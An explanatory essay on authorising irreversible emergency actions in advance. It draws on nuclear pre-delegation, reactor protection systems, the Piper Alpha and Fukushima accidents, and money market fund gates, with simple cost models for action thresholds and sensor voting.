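# Delegating Irreversible Emergency Actions to Local Commanders or Automatic Systems

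## What it means to authorise an irreversible action in advance

Some emergencies develop too fast for anyone to ask permission to act, and others destroy the means of asking. Planners deal with both by authorising a person or machine in advance to take a drastic step once a stated condition holds, without waiting for an order. Military writers call this pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that for centuries naval captains sailed with orders on what to do while out of reach of their governments. Pre-delegation becomes a hard problem when nobody can undo the step.

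In a nuclear power station, sensors measure the reactor's temperature, pressure and neutron flux. If a reading passes a limit that engineers set years earlier, the protection system drives control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction, whether or not anyone in the control room agrees.

In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed a few senior American commanders to fire nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they had no time or no way to reach him. Such a commander could have acted lawfully even if Washington had been destroyed. Burr (2001) published the instructions, with some passages still blacked out, for the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents.

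On many office networks, a program that compares traffic with known intrusion patterns disconnects a suspect machine in a fraction of a second, and the administrator reads about it later.

These arrangements have the same four parts. The principal is the person or body that holds the power and hands some of it on, such as the company that runs the power station, the president, or the owner of the network. The delegate is the officer or machine that will act. The trigger is the condition that, once the delegate judges it met, permits an officer to act or causes a machine to act. That judgement can be wrong, as when a faulty sensor reads high in a cool reactor and makes the control rods fall. The action is the step itself, and it is irreversible if nobody can undo its main effects without unacceptable expense or harm. Delegated authority, or pre-delegation, is permission given before an emergency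 to act in it without a further order.

*The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, describes a general trade-off between competence and control in delegation. Agents able enough to be useful are hard to control, and controls make them less able. Emergency delegation is an extreme case, because the delegate is useful precisely when the principal is absent or too slow to act.

### Lack of time and loss of communication

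The power in a runaway reactor core can climb faster than a person can read a dial, so operators may be too slow to respond even when they are at their desks with every telephone working. Feaver and Geers make a similar point about cyber attacks, which often do their damage before a commander could gather evidence. Even a local officer with full authority may be too late, and only an automated response would be in time. But Feaver and Geers add that the operation behind an attack usually moves at human speed, through many steps at which defenders can catch it.

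Loss of communication is a different difficulty, and it can arise with plenty of time on the clock. A submarine crew that hears nothing for a week has leisure to think. What the crew lacks is any way of knowing whether the silence means that the capital is gone or that an aerial has failed. American planners worried above all about a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order a response. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore did not treat silence alone as enough in their orders to the bomber and missile force, which historians can read in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. They named two conditions together: a nuclear attack on the United States had in fact occurred, as confirmed by set procedures, and the commander could not communicate with the Joint Chiefs. (The censors have left in the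 conditions and removed what they permit.)

A radio link that survives an attack may remove the need to delegate in case contact is lost, but it does not remove the need when a reactor core could overheat in seconds. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) writes that American presidents could later take back nuclear authority partly because warning and communications had improved.

### A person or a machine

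An automatic system can act faster than a person and more consistently, because fear and fatigue do not affect how it applies its rule. But a flaw in the rule will also cause the same error whenever the same conditions recur, and the flaw will be present in every copy of the system at once.

The deeper difference is that an officer can use judgement outside the rule, while an automatic protection system can use only the facts its designers provided for. An officer who receives a report of an attack may doubt it because there has been no political quarrel for months and a real enemy would be unlikely to begin with a single missile. The value of this judgement depends on the emergency. Designers can list most of what matters in a reactor but not in a war, where an officer's doubts may be the last safeguard left or may prevent a necessary response.

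Orders can also leave a person with almost as little discretion as a machine. Knight-Boyle describes American standing orders of the 1960s that prescribed an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Some systems, meanwhile, are less automatic than their reputation suggests. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) reports that someone must first switch on Perimeter, Russia's system for retaliating after a decapitation strike, and that a person still takes part in the decision.

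### Succession, launch on warning and unauthorised use

Delegated authority is easy to confuse with succession, which determines who takes over command. When an American president dies, the whole office passes to the vice president or, if the vice president cannot serve, to the Speaker of the House and on down a list. The successor may decide anything that a president may decide. A delegate has permission only for a particular action under particular conditions, and that permission lapses when the principal is back in contact. Burr notes that Eisenhower's instructions held only until the commander could communicate with the president or whoever was acting in his place.

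Feaver and Geers prefer delegation to "devolution", in which military command passes automatically to the defence secretary and then to the next most senior officer. If communications fail, recover and fail again, devolution could leave several people each believing they are the commander in chief. It may also be unconstitutional. Delegation leaves the legal authority where it was, but it requires more foresight, because the principal has to write instructions for a situation they can only vaguely imagine.

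Launch on warning concerns when to act. It means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. A state can adopt it without delegating authority, since the president can personally order the launch. A state can also delegate authority but give commanders strict orders to wait until warheads have exploded, as the Joint Chiefs' first condition appears to require. Critics often discuss the two practices together because adopting both gives the most junior person the least time to decide.

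Delegated use follows the rules, so it is not unauthorised use. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) uses the political scientist Peter Feaver's definitions. Accidental use is an unintended launch caused by careless handling or bad design. Unauthorised use is a launch that military personnel choose to make without proper permission from the political leadership. A commander who fires within his instructions does neither, even if the attack he is answering turns out not to exist. A government could therefore reduce the risk of unauthorised launches by authorising more launches in advance, so a low risk of unauthorised launch is poor evidence that a command system is safe.

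Delegation can also lead to unauthorised use. Feaver and Geers observe that a commander who may act alone must hold everything a valid launch order requires, so officers further down the chain cannot tell whether his order follows his instructions. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authority, which is legal, from ability, which is physical. The two are often held at different levels. The crew of a British Trident submarine, for example, carries all the information needed to launch, as Narang (2019) notes in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), but having that information does not settle when the crew may use it.

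### Degrees of irreversibility, and two kinds of error

Under the definition, whether an action is irreversible depends mostly on whether it can be undone "at acceptable cost". Operators can restart a reactor after an emergency shutdown, though the owner loses some days of output. An administrator can reconnect a machine in a minute. Feaver and Geers argue that cyber attacks differ from nuclear war in that their effects are often transient and sometimes quickly reversible. But if the disconnected machine handled a hospital's drug orders, reconnecting it after an hour does not undo any harm the delay caused patients.

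Actions also differ in how soon they become irreversible. In the *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published by the State Department, the Joint Chiefs told the commander to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled in flight. The decision to send bombers therefore becomes irreversible hours after the order, and the decision to fire missiles almost at once. The case for delegation also depends on what the action would destroy. Feaver and Geers think it is much stronger for nuclear air-defence missiles than for offensive weapons, in part because the defensive warheads would explode mainly in American and Canadian airspace and put less pressure on the other side to escalate.

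Doing nothing can also have irreversible results, such as a melted reactor core. A delegate can therefore err either by acting when there is no real emergency (a false alarm) or by failing to act when there is one (a miss).

When sensors are imperfect, a stricter trigger, such as requiring two instruments to agree before a reactor's control rods drop, usually means fewer false alarms but more missed emergencies. False alarms are a bigger problem when emergencies are rare. Suppose that a warning system gives a false reading once in 1,000 days, and that a real emergency comes once in 10,000. Even if the system never misses, it will produce about ten false alarms for every real one. That may be tolerable for a shutdown that loses a few days' output, but it clearly is not for a nuclear launch. The harm each error would do therefore determines the action threshold, the degree of certainty at which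 acting becomes better than waiting.

### The always/never dilemma

The nuclear form of this conflict is usually known by Feaver's name for it, the always/never dilemma. Political leaders want a weapon that always works when they properly order its use and is never used otherwise. The Pentagon accepts both demands. In a 2020 handbook quoted by the Congressional Research Service, its description of the command network states that the president needs the means to authorise nuclear use in a crisis and to prevent unauthorised or accidental use.

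The always/never dilemma arises because measures that support one demand tend to weaken the other. A permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters a code, supports "never", but it defeats "always" if everyone with the code is dead. Pre-delegation supports "always" but weakens "never". It would be useless if the commander had to wait for a code from the capital, so the principal must give up the lock or hand over the code, and then rely on the commander's integrity. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons more closely than other arms, and judge that pre-delegation favours "always" at the expense of the other two.

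The dilemma only partly corresponds to the distinction between misses and false alarms. A weapon that fails to fire on a proper order is a miss. But a commander who follows his instructions and fires because a flock of geese on radar looks like an attack has obeyed the rule "never without authorisation" while causing what the rule exists to prevent. Once the principal delegates, the wording of the trigger has to guard against such mistakes, as the chain of command did before.

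Feaver also distinguishes two ways states respond. Under assertive control, leaders keep the power to use the weapons, while under delegative control they pass it down. Narang connects this distinction to what happens when communication is lost. An assertive system fails safe because the weapons are not used without orders from above, whereas a delegative system fails deadly because those who hold the weapons can still use them.

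Arceneaux treats delegative and assertive control as the ends of a spectrum, and Narang objects that even a spectrum misleads if it is static. Someone in the field has to fire the weapon, so every state that means to use its weapons must hand over the ability to do so at some point, and it is most useful to know when. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) sorts states by that timing. Under delegative control, leaders hand over the ability in peacetime. Under assertive control, they do so late in a crisis, after serious fighting. Under conditional control, which falls between the two, they keep a tight hold in peacetime and release it early in a crisis, as forces mobilise. Arceneaux considers assertive control the least likely to cause escalation, but says it may leave a state unable to answer a first strike. Conditional control carries a distinct risk because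 an adversary may take the sudden rise in readiness for preparation to attack.

### If the authorisation were public

That last danger does not arise in a power station. Publishing the temperature at which a reactor shuts itself down does not make the fuel heat any faster. The reactor is a fixed environment, meaning that the rate and form of emergencies do not depend on who has authority to act.

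If a program disconnects suspected intruders according to a published rule, intruders will study the rule. Some will keep their traffic just below the limit. Others may forge traffic that appears to come from a hospital, so that the program cuts the hospital off. The forged traffic is an induced trigger, a trigger condition that someone else brings about on purpose. Induced triggers occur in a reactive environment, where others change their behaviour because they know or guess what the principal has authorised.

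Burr reports that Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read his instructions, while his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected them to leak and feared that allies would then restrict the weapons or even expel American forces. An enemy who learns that killing the president will not prevent retaliation may decide against killing him. This is why a government might choose commitment, binding itself in advance to a response so that others take it into account. But the enemy may instead conclude that a nervous commander could fire at any hour, and choose pre-emption, striking first because it expects to be struck soon. Delegation can thus raise or lower crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first.

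Even when the authorisation is secret, such an opponent guesses what it allows, perhaps wrongly, and acts on that guess. Before asking how reliable the sensor or the officer is, a principal therefore needs to ask whether the danger would change if the authorisation were published.

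## Emergencies governed by a fixed physical process

In a fixed environment such as a reactor, the principal can treat the emergency as a problem of probabilities, harms and time. The same approach applies to a fire on an oil platform, although the people working there complicate it.

### The action threshold

Suppose that acting costs A whether or not the emergency is real, and that a real emergency costs L if nobody acts. Suppose too that action taken in time prevents the whole loss. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, ignoring it costs pL on average, while acting costs A every time. Acting is cheaper when A is less than pL, which means when

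p > A/L.

This ratio is the action threshold in its simplest form. If acting causes 1 unit of harm and a disaster causes 50, the threshold is 0.02, so the delegate should act on any alarm with more than a 2% chance of being real.

For the automatic shutdown of a reactor, the ratio A/L is far smaller. If a shutdown costs $3 million in lost output and a meltdown costs $30 billion, the threshold is one in 10,000, so the owner should accept thousands of false alarms for each real emergency. If a mistaken action would do nearly as much harm as the emergency, A/L is close to 1, and the delegate should act only when almost certain that the emergency is real.

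The threshold rises if the action prevents only part of the loss. If it prevents half, the threshold is 2A/L, or 0.04 in the first example.

A and L also have to include everyone's losses, but a delegate may bear only some of them. A manager who is held personally responsible for every lost day of production, but would share the blame for a disaster with many others, will have a much higher threshold for acting than the public would choose, even with permission to act.

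### What waiting costs

So far the delegate has had to act at once or never. Usually there is a third course, which is to check first. Suppose that a short delay reveals for certain whether the emergency is real, but that in a real emergency there is a chance h that the delay makes protection too late. If the alarm is false, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, the cost is L with probability h and A otherwise. On average, waiting costs

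p[hL + (1 − h)A].

If A is still 1, L is still 50, and the alarm has a one-in-ten chance of being real (p = 0.1), the expected loss is 1 from acting at once and 5 from ignoring the alarm. If h is 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (15 + 0.7) = 1.57, so the delegate should act now. If h is 0.1, it is 0.1 × (5 + 0.9) = 0.59, so the delegate should wait, even though p is five times the simple threshold of 0.02.

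Delaying action to check the alarm saves A when the alarm is false, an expected saving of (1 − p)A, or 0.9. It adds a loss of L − A when the check takes too long to stop a real emergency, an expected loss of ph(L − A), or 4.9h. The delay breaks even when h is about 0.18.

A delegate who can check first should act at once only if p exceeds A/[A + h(L − A)]. That threshold is about 17% when h is 0.1, about 6% when h is 0.3, and A/L, or 2%, when any delay is certain to be fatal.

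Asking headquarters for permission also causes a delay, which in the formula is beneficial only if the answer brings information. Suppose headquarters knows nothing the delegate doesn't, and simply approves the action after the delay. The losses then include those from false alarms as well as those from waiting. At h = 0.1, the average loss rises from 0.59 to 1.49, which is worse than acting without asking. So the case for delegation depends partly on speed and partly on whether anyone higher up knows more than the person on the spot.

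Real delays are more complicated, because a check seldom gives a definite answer and h grows by the minute. A first two-minute check may therefore be worth making even when a second is not. In a runaway reactor, h is close to 1 for any check a person could make. When water is boiling away over several hours, the operators have time to look at a second gauge.

### When keeping options open fails

Economists have a general argument for waiting before an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made it for natural environments that development would permanently destroy, and Claude Henry published the same idea that year. Suppose building on wild land is worth 10, and leaving it wild will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. Building is worth more than the average value of leaving it wild, which is 8. But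 if the owner will learn the true value next year, they can wait, then build if it is 0 and preserve the land if it is 16. Waiting is worth 13 on average, less a year's income from the building.

Economists call the difference of 3 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The 0.9 that a delegate saves by checking an alarm is the same kind of gain.

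The argument depends on information arriving while the decision-maker waits. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the only way to learn what lies under a field is to dig it up, an owner who leaves it alone learns nothing. Hanemann (1989) shows in *Information and the concept of option value* that this option value can never exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. He also finds that some of the results change when the choice is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. This matters in emergencies because an operator can sometimes lower a reactor's power by a tenth while finding out more.

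In Arrow and Fisher's case, only development is irreversible, since land left wild this year can still be developed next year. In a reactor that is losing its coolant, both choices may be irreversible. Flooding the core with dirty water may ruin the reactor, and leaving the core dry may melt it. The OECD similarly notes that in public policy, both the costs of acting and the benefits lost by not acting can be irreversible. A rule against irreversible steps gives no guidance when every option includes one. The waiting formula still works because it counts the loss of L − A against waiting whenever protection comes too late.

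*Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) adds delegation to the irreversibility argument. It models a series of office-holders who each decide how much to pollute. The pollution accumulates, and past some unknown tipping point a catastrophe can happen at any moment. They may already have passed that point. If office-holders are too ready to believe they have, they see little left to protect and pollute too much, so a cap on early pollution helps, at least when the other possible tipping point, the one still ahead, is either very near or very far off. If they are too sure that they have not yet passed it, they pollute less than society would want, and a minimum may work better than a cap.

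These delegates are governments with years to decide, so the model is not a direct basis for night-shift rules. But it is useful in showing that a limit on any delegate's discretion should counter the bias that the delegate actually has. If a plant manager is biased towards keeping production going, a duty to shut down under stated conditions will counter that bias more effectively than permission to shut down.

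### Two sensors out of three

The value of p when an alarm sounds depends on the instruments. Suppose each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, whether conditions are safe or dangerous. Engineers commonly install three and set the reactor to shut down when at least two read above the limit. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.01³. The system is therefore wrong with probability 0.000298, or about 0.03% of the time.

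| Shut down when | False alarm in a safe reactor | Miss in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| a single sensor reads high | 1% | 1% |
| any one of three reads high | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| at least two of three read high | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| all three read high | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Requiring all three sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but triples the misses of a single sensor. Requiring two out of three to agree cuts both errors by a factor of more than thirty compared with a single sensor. It also lets technicians take one sensor out for testing while the other two keep operating.

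All this depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If a tenth of each sensor's errors have a shared cause, perhaps because a technician calibrated all three against the same faulty gauge, then all three are wrong together 0.1% of the time. The vote then fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as before. Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring the failure rate below 0.1%, and if every error is shared, the vote fails as often as a single sensor does.

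The accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, also had a common cause of this kind, though it affected the power supply rather than the sensors. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake hit on 11 March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically, as designed. Shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the fuel continues to give off heat, at first about 6 or 7% of what it produces at full power, so it still needs cooling. Suzuki (2026) recounts in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* that the tsunami flooded the underground switchboard and the emergency diesel generator, while the collapse of power towers cut the line from outside. Multiplying the small probabilities of losing each supply would have underestimated the risk of losing them together, because the failures were not independent.

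The loss of power also disabled Unit 1's isolation condenser, which cools the core without pumps by turning steam from the reactor back into water that runs down into the core. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the condenser's valves closed almost completely when all power failed, and that it did not work from then on. The designers had set the valves to close on a loss of control power because that might mean a broken pipe, in which case closing them is safe, but this time it cut off the core's cooling. An automatic system needs a default for when it has no information, and no default is safe in every emergency.

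### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform connected by pipelines to neighbouring platforms, including Tartan and Claymore. It exploded and burned on the night of 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The judge Lord Cullen held a public inquiry, and Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* sets out its findings for engineers.

The first explosion, at about 22.00, was also a common cause of failure. The owners had added gas-processing equipment to a platform designed for oil and put it next to the control room and underneath the radio room and electrical supply. According to Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers, the blast disabled nearly all the emergency systems. Communication with the other platforms was lost immediately.

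Tartan and Claymore were meanwhile pumping oil into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. An emergency valve on the burning platform should have kept that oil out, but it seems not to have closed tightly, and the oil flowed back into the fire. It collected in a burning pool that heated the high-pressure gas pipelines, the first of which burst at about 22.20. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 22.40 and Claymore at about 23.00.

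The managers on the other platforms knew that something was wrong but not how bad it was. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* says they assumed someone would tell them to shut down if necessary. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* goes further, saying that the crews could see Piper Alpha burning but did not feel empowered to stop production without instructions from the shore.

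By the formula, this should have been an easy decision. Stopping the pumps would have delayed some hours of output, but the oil would not have been lost. The managers could see that the platform was on fire, and an order from shore could have told them little more. But they took the silence from the platform as a sign that all was well enough, when the explosion had cut off the people best placed to warn them. A standing order to shut down if they lost contact with a burning neighbour, unless told otherwise, would have made that silence a reason to stop pumping.

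Macleod and Richardson think that closing the oil lines earlier would probably have helped, but that releasing the pressure in the gas lines sooner would almost certainly not have, because the other platforms could not burn off enough gas in time. They also regard Piper Alpha as doomed once the first gas line burst. That left twenty minutes to act, and the managers may not have heard of the explosion until near the end of that time. Authority that they had to discover or argue about during the emergency was of little use, so the case is stronger evidence for settling authority beforehand than for the claim that prompt action on the night would have saved the platform.

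Local authority also did harm that night. The fire on Piper Alpha began because operators, who had the authority to restart a pump, apparently did so without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The paperwork was in another office, filed by trade rather than by location. The person on the spot is the better judge only if they have the relevant facts.

Piper Alpha's own manager also had the authority to order people to leave, but did not. According to the government's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990), Lord Cullen thought instructions might have significantly reduced the number of deaths in the living quarters. In *Practical Emergency Management* (1995), Larken, a retired rear admiral who trained managers of dangerous plants, quotes the inquiry's judgement that the post demands "a level of command ability which is not a feature of normal management posts".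 In his experience, managers under pressure slid back into the details of damage control and neglected the larger decisions. Companies choose these managers mainly for running production well, which is poor preparation for an emergency they may face once in a career or never.

### Seawater at Fukushima, 2011

At Fukushima, the plant kept its link to headquarters and received an instruction over it to stop injecting seawater. On 12 March, the day after the tsunami, staff were cooling Unit 1 with fresh water from a fire engine and were about to run out. Seawater was unlimited, but salt can leave a reactor unusable. Critics later accused the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), of hesitating to save its property. TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater* responds that with no fresh water left, the company had no other conceivable choice.

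TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* gives that answer some support. At around noon the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations to use seawater, and the company's president approved. Yoshida ordered the switch at 14.54, when nearly all of the roughly 80,000 litres of fresh water had been pumped in. At 15.36, just before the hoses were ready, an explosion in the reactor building damaged them. At about 18.05 news reached the site that the industry minister had used his legal powers to order the injection, and seawater began to flow at about 19.04.

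About twenty minutes later, TEPCO's liaison officer at the prime minister's office reported that the office had not yet approved the injection. Headquarters decided to suspend it. They supposed that the prime minister and his advisers were still debating whether seawater was necessary, and felt that they could not go ahead without him. The liaison officer expected the pause to be short. Yoshida judged that continuing was the most important step in keeping the accident from getting worse, and he kept the water running. He quietly told his staff to ignore the suspension, then announced it over the video link, so headquarters believed that the pumping had stopped.

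TEPCO is describing its own conduct and has an interest in looking decisive. But its account that headquarters gave the wrong order and its site manager disobeyed is probably reliable, because the company would gain little by inventing it.

Under the waiting formula, there was little reason to order a pause. Nobody doubted that the emergency was real, so p was 1 and a delay could not help by exposing a false alarm. Most of the harm from acting had already been done, since salt water had been entering the reactor for twenty minutes. The advisers might have discovered a danger from seawater that the site had overlooked, but they could investigate while the pumps ran. A pause could lead to irreversible damage to uncovered fuel, although it can look like the cautious choice because a pump is easy to restart.

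Yoshida's decision was sound given what he knew, although later simulations suggest that little of the water reached the core at that stage. His case is also an imperfect example of delegated authority, because headquarters had withdrawn its noon approval by the evening, and he continued without permission and hid the fact. An organisation cannot arrange for the right person to disobey, and a headquarters misinformed about one reactor may make bad decisions about the next. A better rule, set in advance, would have allowed the superintendent to start cooling with any available water, and allowed only someone with a stated technical reason to order him to stop.

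Events at Unit 3, another reactor on the same site, count against simply trusting the people nearest the danger. Early on 13 March, its operators stopped an emergency cooling pump because they feared it would fail. They did not yet have another way to get water into the core, which went without for hours. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, by the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, lists the handling of alternative water injection at Unit 3 among the problems with the on-site response, which it compared with the response at the neighbouring Daini plant. Stopping a protective action can be as irreversible as starting one, so a delegation should cover both decisions.

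### When the people inside adapt

One objection to calling a plant a fixed environment is that the people in it adjust to its safeguards. Piper Alpha's fire pumps could start automatically, but they drew in seawater through pipes below the platform, where divers worked, and a pump starting up could injure a diver nearby. The crew therefore switched the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the sea, which was so often that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. On the night of the fire, someone had to reach the pumps to start them, and the smoke and flames made that impossible. Macleod and Richardson report that no water from the platform's own system reached the fires.

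The crew had reason to fear a false start, because a few years earlier the pumps had sucked a diver into a pipe, though he survived. His colleagues could picture another false start far more easily than a fire that might never come. In the formula's terms, they gave A a great deal of weight and L very little. Other platforms protected divers by switching off the automatic start only while a diver was close to an inlet. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990), reporting on the inquiry, adds that Piper Alpha kept its practice despite a recommendation to change it. It also notes that scale would have blocked many of the water outlets even if the pumps had started, so the switch was not the only cause of the failure.

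Operators may also adapt to an automatic shutdown by trusting it and running the plant nearer its limits, so that the rate of emergencies comes to depend on the protection in place. Simple mistakes are a separate problem. Larken mentions a gas leak during which a control-room operator accidentally overrode the emergency shutdown and cut off the fire pumps. The gas reached the turbine intakes but, by luck, did not explode. Clearer switches might prevent such an error, but they would not have kept Piper Alpha's pumps on automatic, because the crew deliberately took them off it.

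The objection is right that a plant will not have the reliability its designer calculated. A safeguard that the crew leaves on for only one day in ten will prevent about a tenth of the loss its designer promised it would. But the owner can find this out. The crew on Piper Alpha had no wish to hide the setting of the pumps and nothing to gain from a fire, and an auditor could have seen the setting by looking at the switch. Lord Cullen wanted audits to cover what people do as well as what the procedures tell them to do. When staff are honest, such an audit can correct the reliability estimates. It offers much less protection against an outsider who studies the sensors to make them give false readings.

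## Environments that respond to a known power to act

A short cost model shows how much depends on whether an environment is fixed or reactive. Call the principal's policy d, which here means either delegating an action or keeping the decision at the top. The expected loss in a year is

r(d)L(d) + f(d)A,

where r is the rate of real emergencies, L is the loss in each one, f is the rate of needless actions and A is the cost of each needless action. L(d) includes whatever the action costs when the emergency is real.

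In a fixed environment, r does not depend on d, and f depends only on the accuracy of the trigger. An environment is reactive if r, f or the loss per emergency changes because others know or guess the policy.

Suppose an emergency occurs once in 50 years without delegation and causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 2.0 a year. Delegation starts the response sooner and cuts the loss in each emergency to 40, but the delegate also acts needlessly about once a century, which causes a loss of 50. In a fixed environment, the expected loss falls to 0.02 × 40 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.3 a year, so delegation is worthwhile.

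Now let others find out. The policy may then deter attacks, provoke pre-emption or invite induced triggers.

| Policy and reaction | r | L | f | A | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 2% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Delegation, fixed environment | 2% | 40 | 1% | 50 | 1.3 |
| Delegation, deterrence | 0.5% | 40 | 1% | 50 | 0.7 |
| Delegation, pre-emption | 4% | 40 | 1% | 50 | 2.1 |
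| Delegation, induced triggers | 2% | 40 | 3% | 50 | 2.3 |

The delegate is the same officer or machine in every row with delegation, yet the loss ranges from about a third of the loss without delegation to 15% above it. If f stays at 1%, delegation stops reducing the loss once r passes 3.75%. If r stays at 2%, it stops doing so once f passes 2.4%. The principal can't learn from testing the sensors which side of these thresholds the real values of f and r fall on, because those values depend on what other people decide to do.

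Opponents can also choose emergencies that the delegated action does little to prevent. If L were 80 instead of 40, the expected loss would be 2.1, even if attacks and needless actions were no more common.

Nobody can measure how often a rule on nuclear launches deters or provokes an attack, but financial regulators have granted emergency powers under published rules, and daily records show how investors reacted. These emergency actions are milder than most that raise the problem of delegation. A closed market can reopen, and a fund that stops withdrawals can resume them, although a company that missed its payroll in the meantime cannot undo that. The people reacting are also a large group of investors protecting their own money, rather than an enemy.

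### The power to stop withdrawals from money market funds

A money market fund takes in cash from households and companies, lends it for short periods, and lets investors withdraw on any working day. Prime funds lend mostly to banks and companies, and those loans may be hard to sell in a panic. In September 2008, one prime fund's losses on the failed bank Lehman Brothers set off a run on the others.

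In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, adopted a remedy that took effect in 2016. If a fund's weekly liquid assets (cash, government debt and anything else that turns into cash within a week) fell below 30% of its total assets, its board could stop withdrawals ("close a gate") for up to ten business days in any 90-day period. The board could also charge a fee of up to 2% on withdrawals. The SEC was the principal, each board was a delegate, and the 30% line was the trigger. The SEC hoped frightened investors would calm down during the pause.

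Earlier that year, Cipriani, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs*, had shown in a model how such a power could cause the run it was meant to stop. In the model, a fund keeps enough cash for everyone who will need money soon and puts the rest in longer-term investments. If it has to sell those investments early, it loses part of their value. Some investors learn that a shock has hit the investments but will not know until later whether the damage is serious. They can leave at once with their money intact or wait for the news.

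If the fund has no gate, informed investors wait for the news. They can still withdraw in full if it is bad, because by the model's assumption they are few enough for the fund to pay them all by selling some investments early. If the news is good, those who do not need cash yet earn a return by staying.

A gate removes investors' safe exit by stopping withdrawals. When there is bad news, informed investors all ask for their money alongside those who need it that day. The cash runs out, and the board closes the gate. Anyone still invested has to wait for the investments to mature and bear the loss.

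Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that an investor with 100 in the fund gains 2 on average by waiting if the news is good. If the news is bad, there is one chance in four that the gate closes before the investor gets out, at a cost of 16. If p is the chance of good news, waiting is worth

2p − 4(1 − p)

compared with leaving now. That is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Without the gate, waiting is worth 2p, which is never negative, so an investor who thinks the odds are even stays in the fund without a gate and leaves the fund with one.

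Fees have the same effect in the model. Even a tiny fee causes an early run if the chance of good news is low enough.

The board might try to prevent this by promising never to close the gate, but Cipriani and colleagues explain why investors could reasonably doubt that promise. Once too many people ask for their money, closing the gate can be best for the fund's investors as a group, because it saves the fund from selling at a loss. A board that looks after its investors would then break the promise, and those who ran early would have been right to do so. The model leaves out the harm that a run on one fund does to others, and including it would strengthen the case against gates.

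The Investment Company Institute, the trade association for American funds, was not persuaded by the model. Its *"Preemptive Runs" and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees* called the model an interesting theoretical insight but quoted the baseball player Yogi Berra on how theory and practice differ.

### The run of March 2020

The pandemic was the practical test. In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, institutional investors such as companies and pension funds withdrew $96 billion from the prime funds that served them, about 30% of those funds' assets.

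Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, compared daily flows at these funds during the two weeks with flows in the month before. In the quiet month, a fund's weekly liquid assets had no measurable effect on its outflows. In the crisis, a fund whose liquid share was 6.5 percentage points lower (one standard deviation) lost about an extra 0.9% of its assets every day, a third of the average daily outflow. The effect was stronger near the trigger. Among funds with a liquid share below 40%, the same difference in liquidity went with extra outflows of about 2% a day, a third more than among funds above 50%.

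Li and colleagues tested whether investors were simply leaving funds that were short of cash, regardless of the rule about gates. They looked at daily liquid assets, which turn into cash overnight and which funds also reported every day. The power to close a gate did not depend on this figure, but investors worried only about getting paid should have watched it at least as closely. It had no significant effect on outflows.

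They also examined the 2008 run, when institutional prime funds had no gates and lost a similar share of their assets in a similar time. Each percentage point of weekly liquid assets changed daily flows by about 0.02 percentage points in 2008, compared with 0.14 in 2020. This comparison is weaker because investors in 2008 had no official figure for weekly liquid assets to watch, and the researchers had to estimate one from weekly data.

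Causation might also have run the other way, with withdrawals draining a fund's liquid assets. To test this, Li and colleagues used debts whose repayment dates were fixed before the crisis. Each dollar that came due raised weekly liquid assets by about 60 cents, and liquidity gained in this way still reduced outflows. The test addresses reverse causation, but it cannot separate fear of a gate from fear of a cash shortage, because a repaid debt relieves both. The evidence for fear of a gate therefore comes mainly from the difference between the weekly and daily figures. Li and colleagues also checked other explanations, including the riskiness of each fund's loans and the sophistication of its investors, but the effect of the weekly figure remained.

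There is good evidence that gates made the run worse, but it does not show that they started it. Prime funds lost about 30% of their assets in both this run and the 2008 run, which is a reason to doubt that gates were the cause.

No fund closed its gate or charged a fee in March 2020. Only one fell below the 30% line and so gained the power to do either. Its investors kept leaving, and in July it decided to shut down. In the cost model, f was zero and any harm came through r. An inspector looking for abuse of authority by the boards would have found none.

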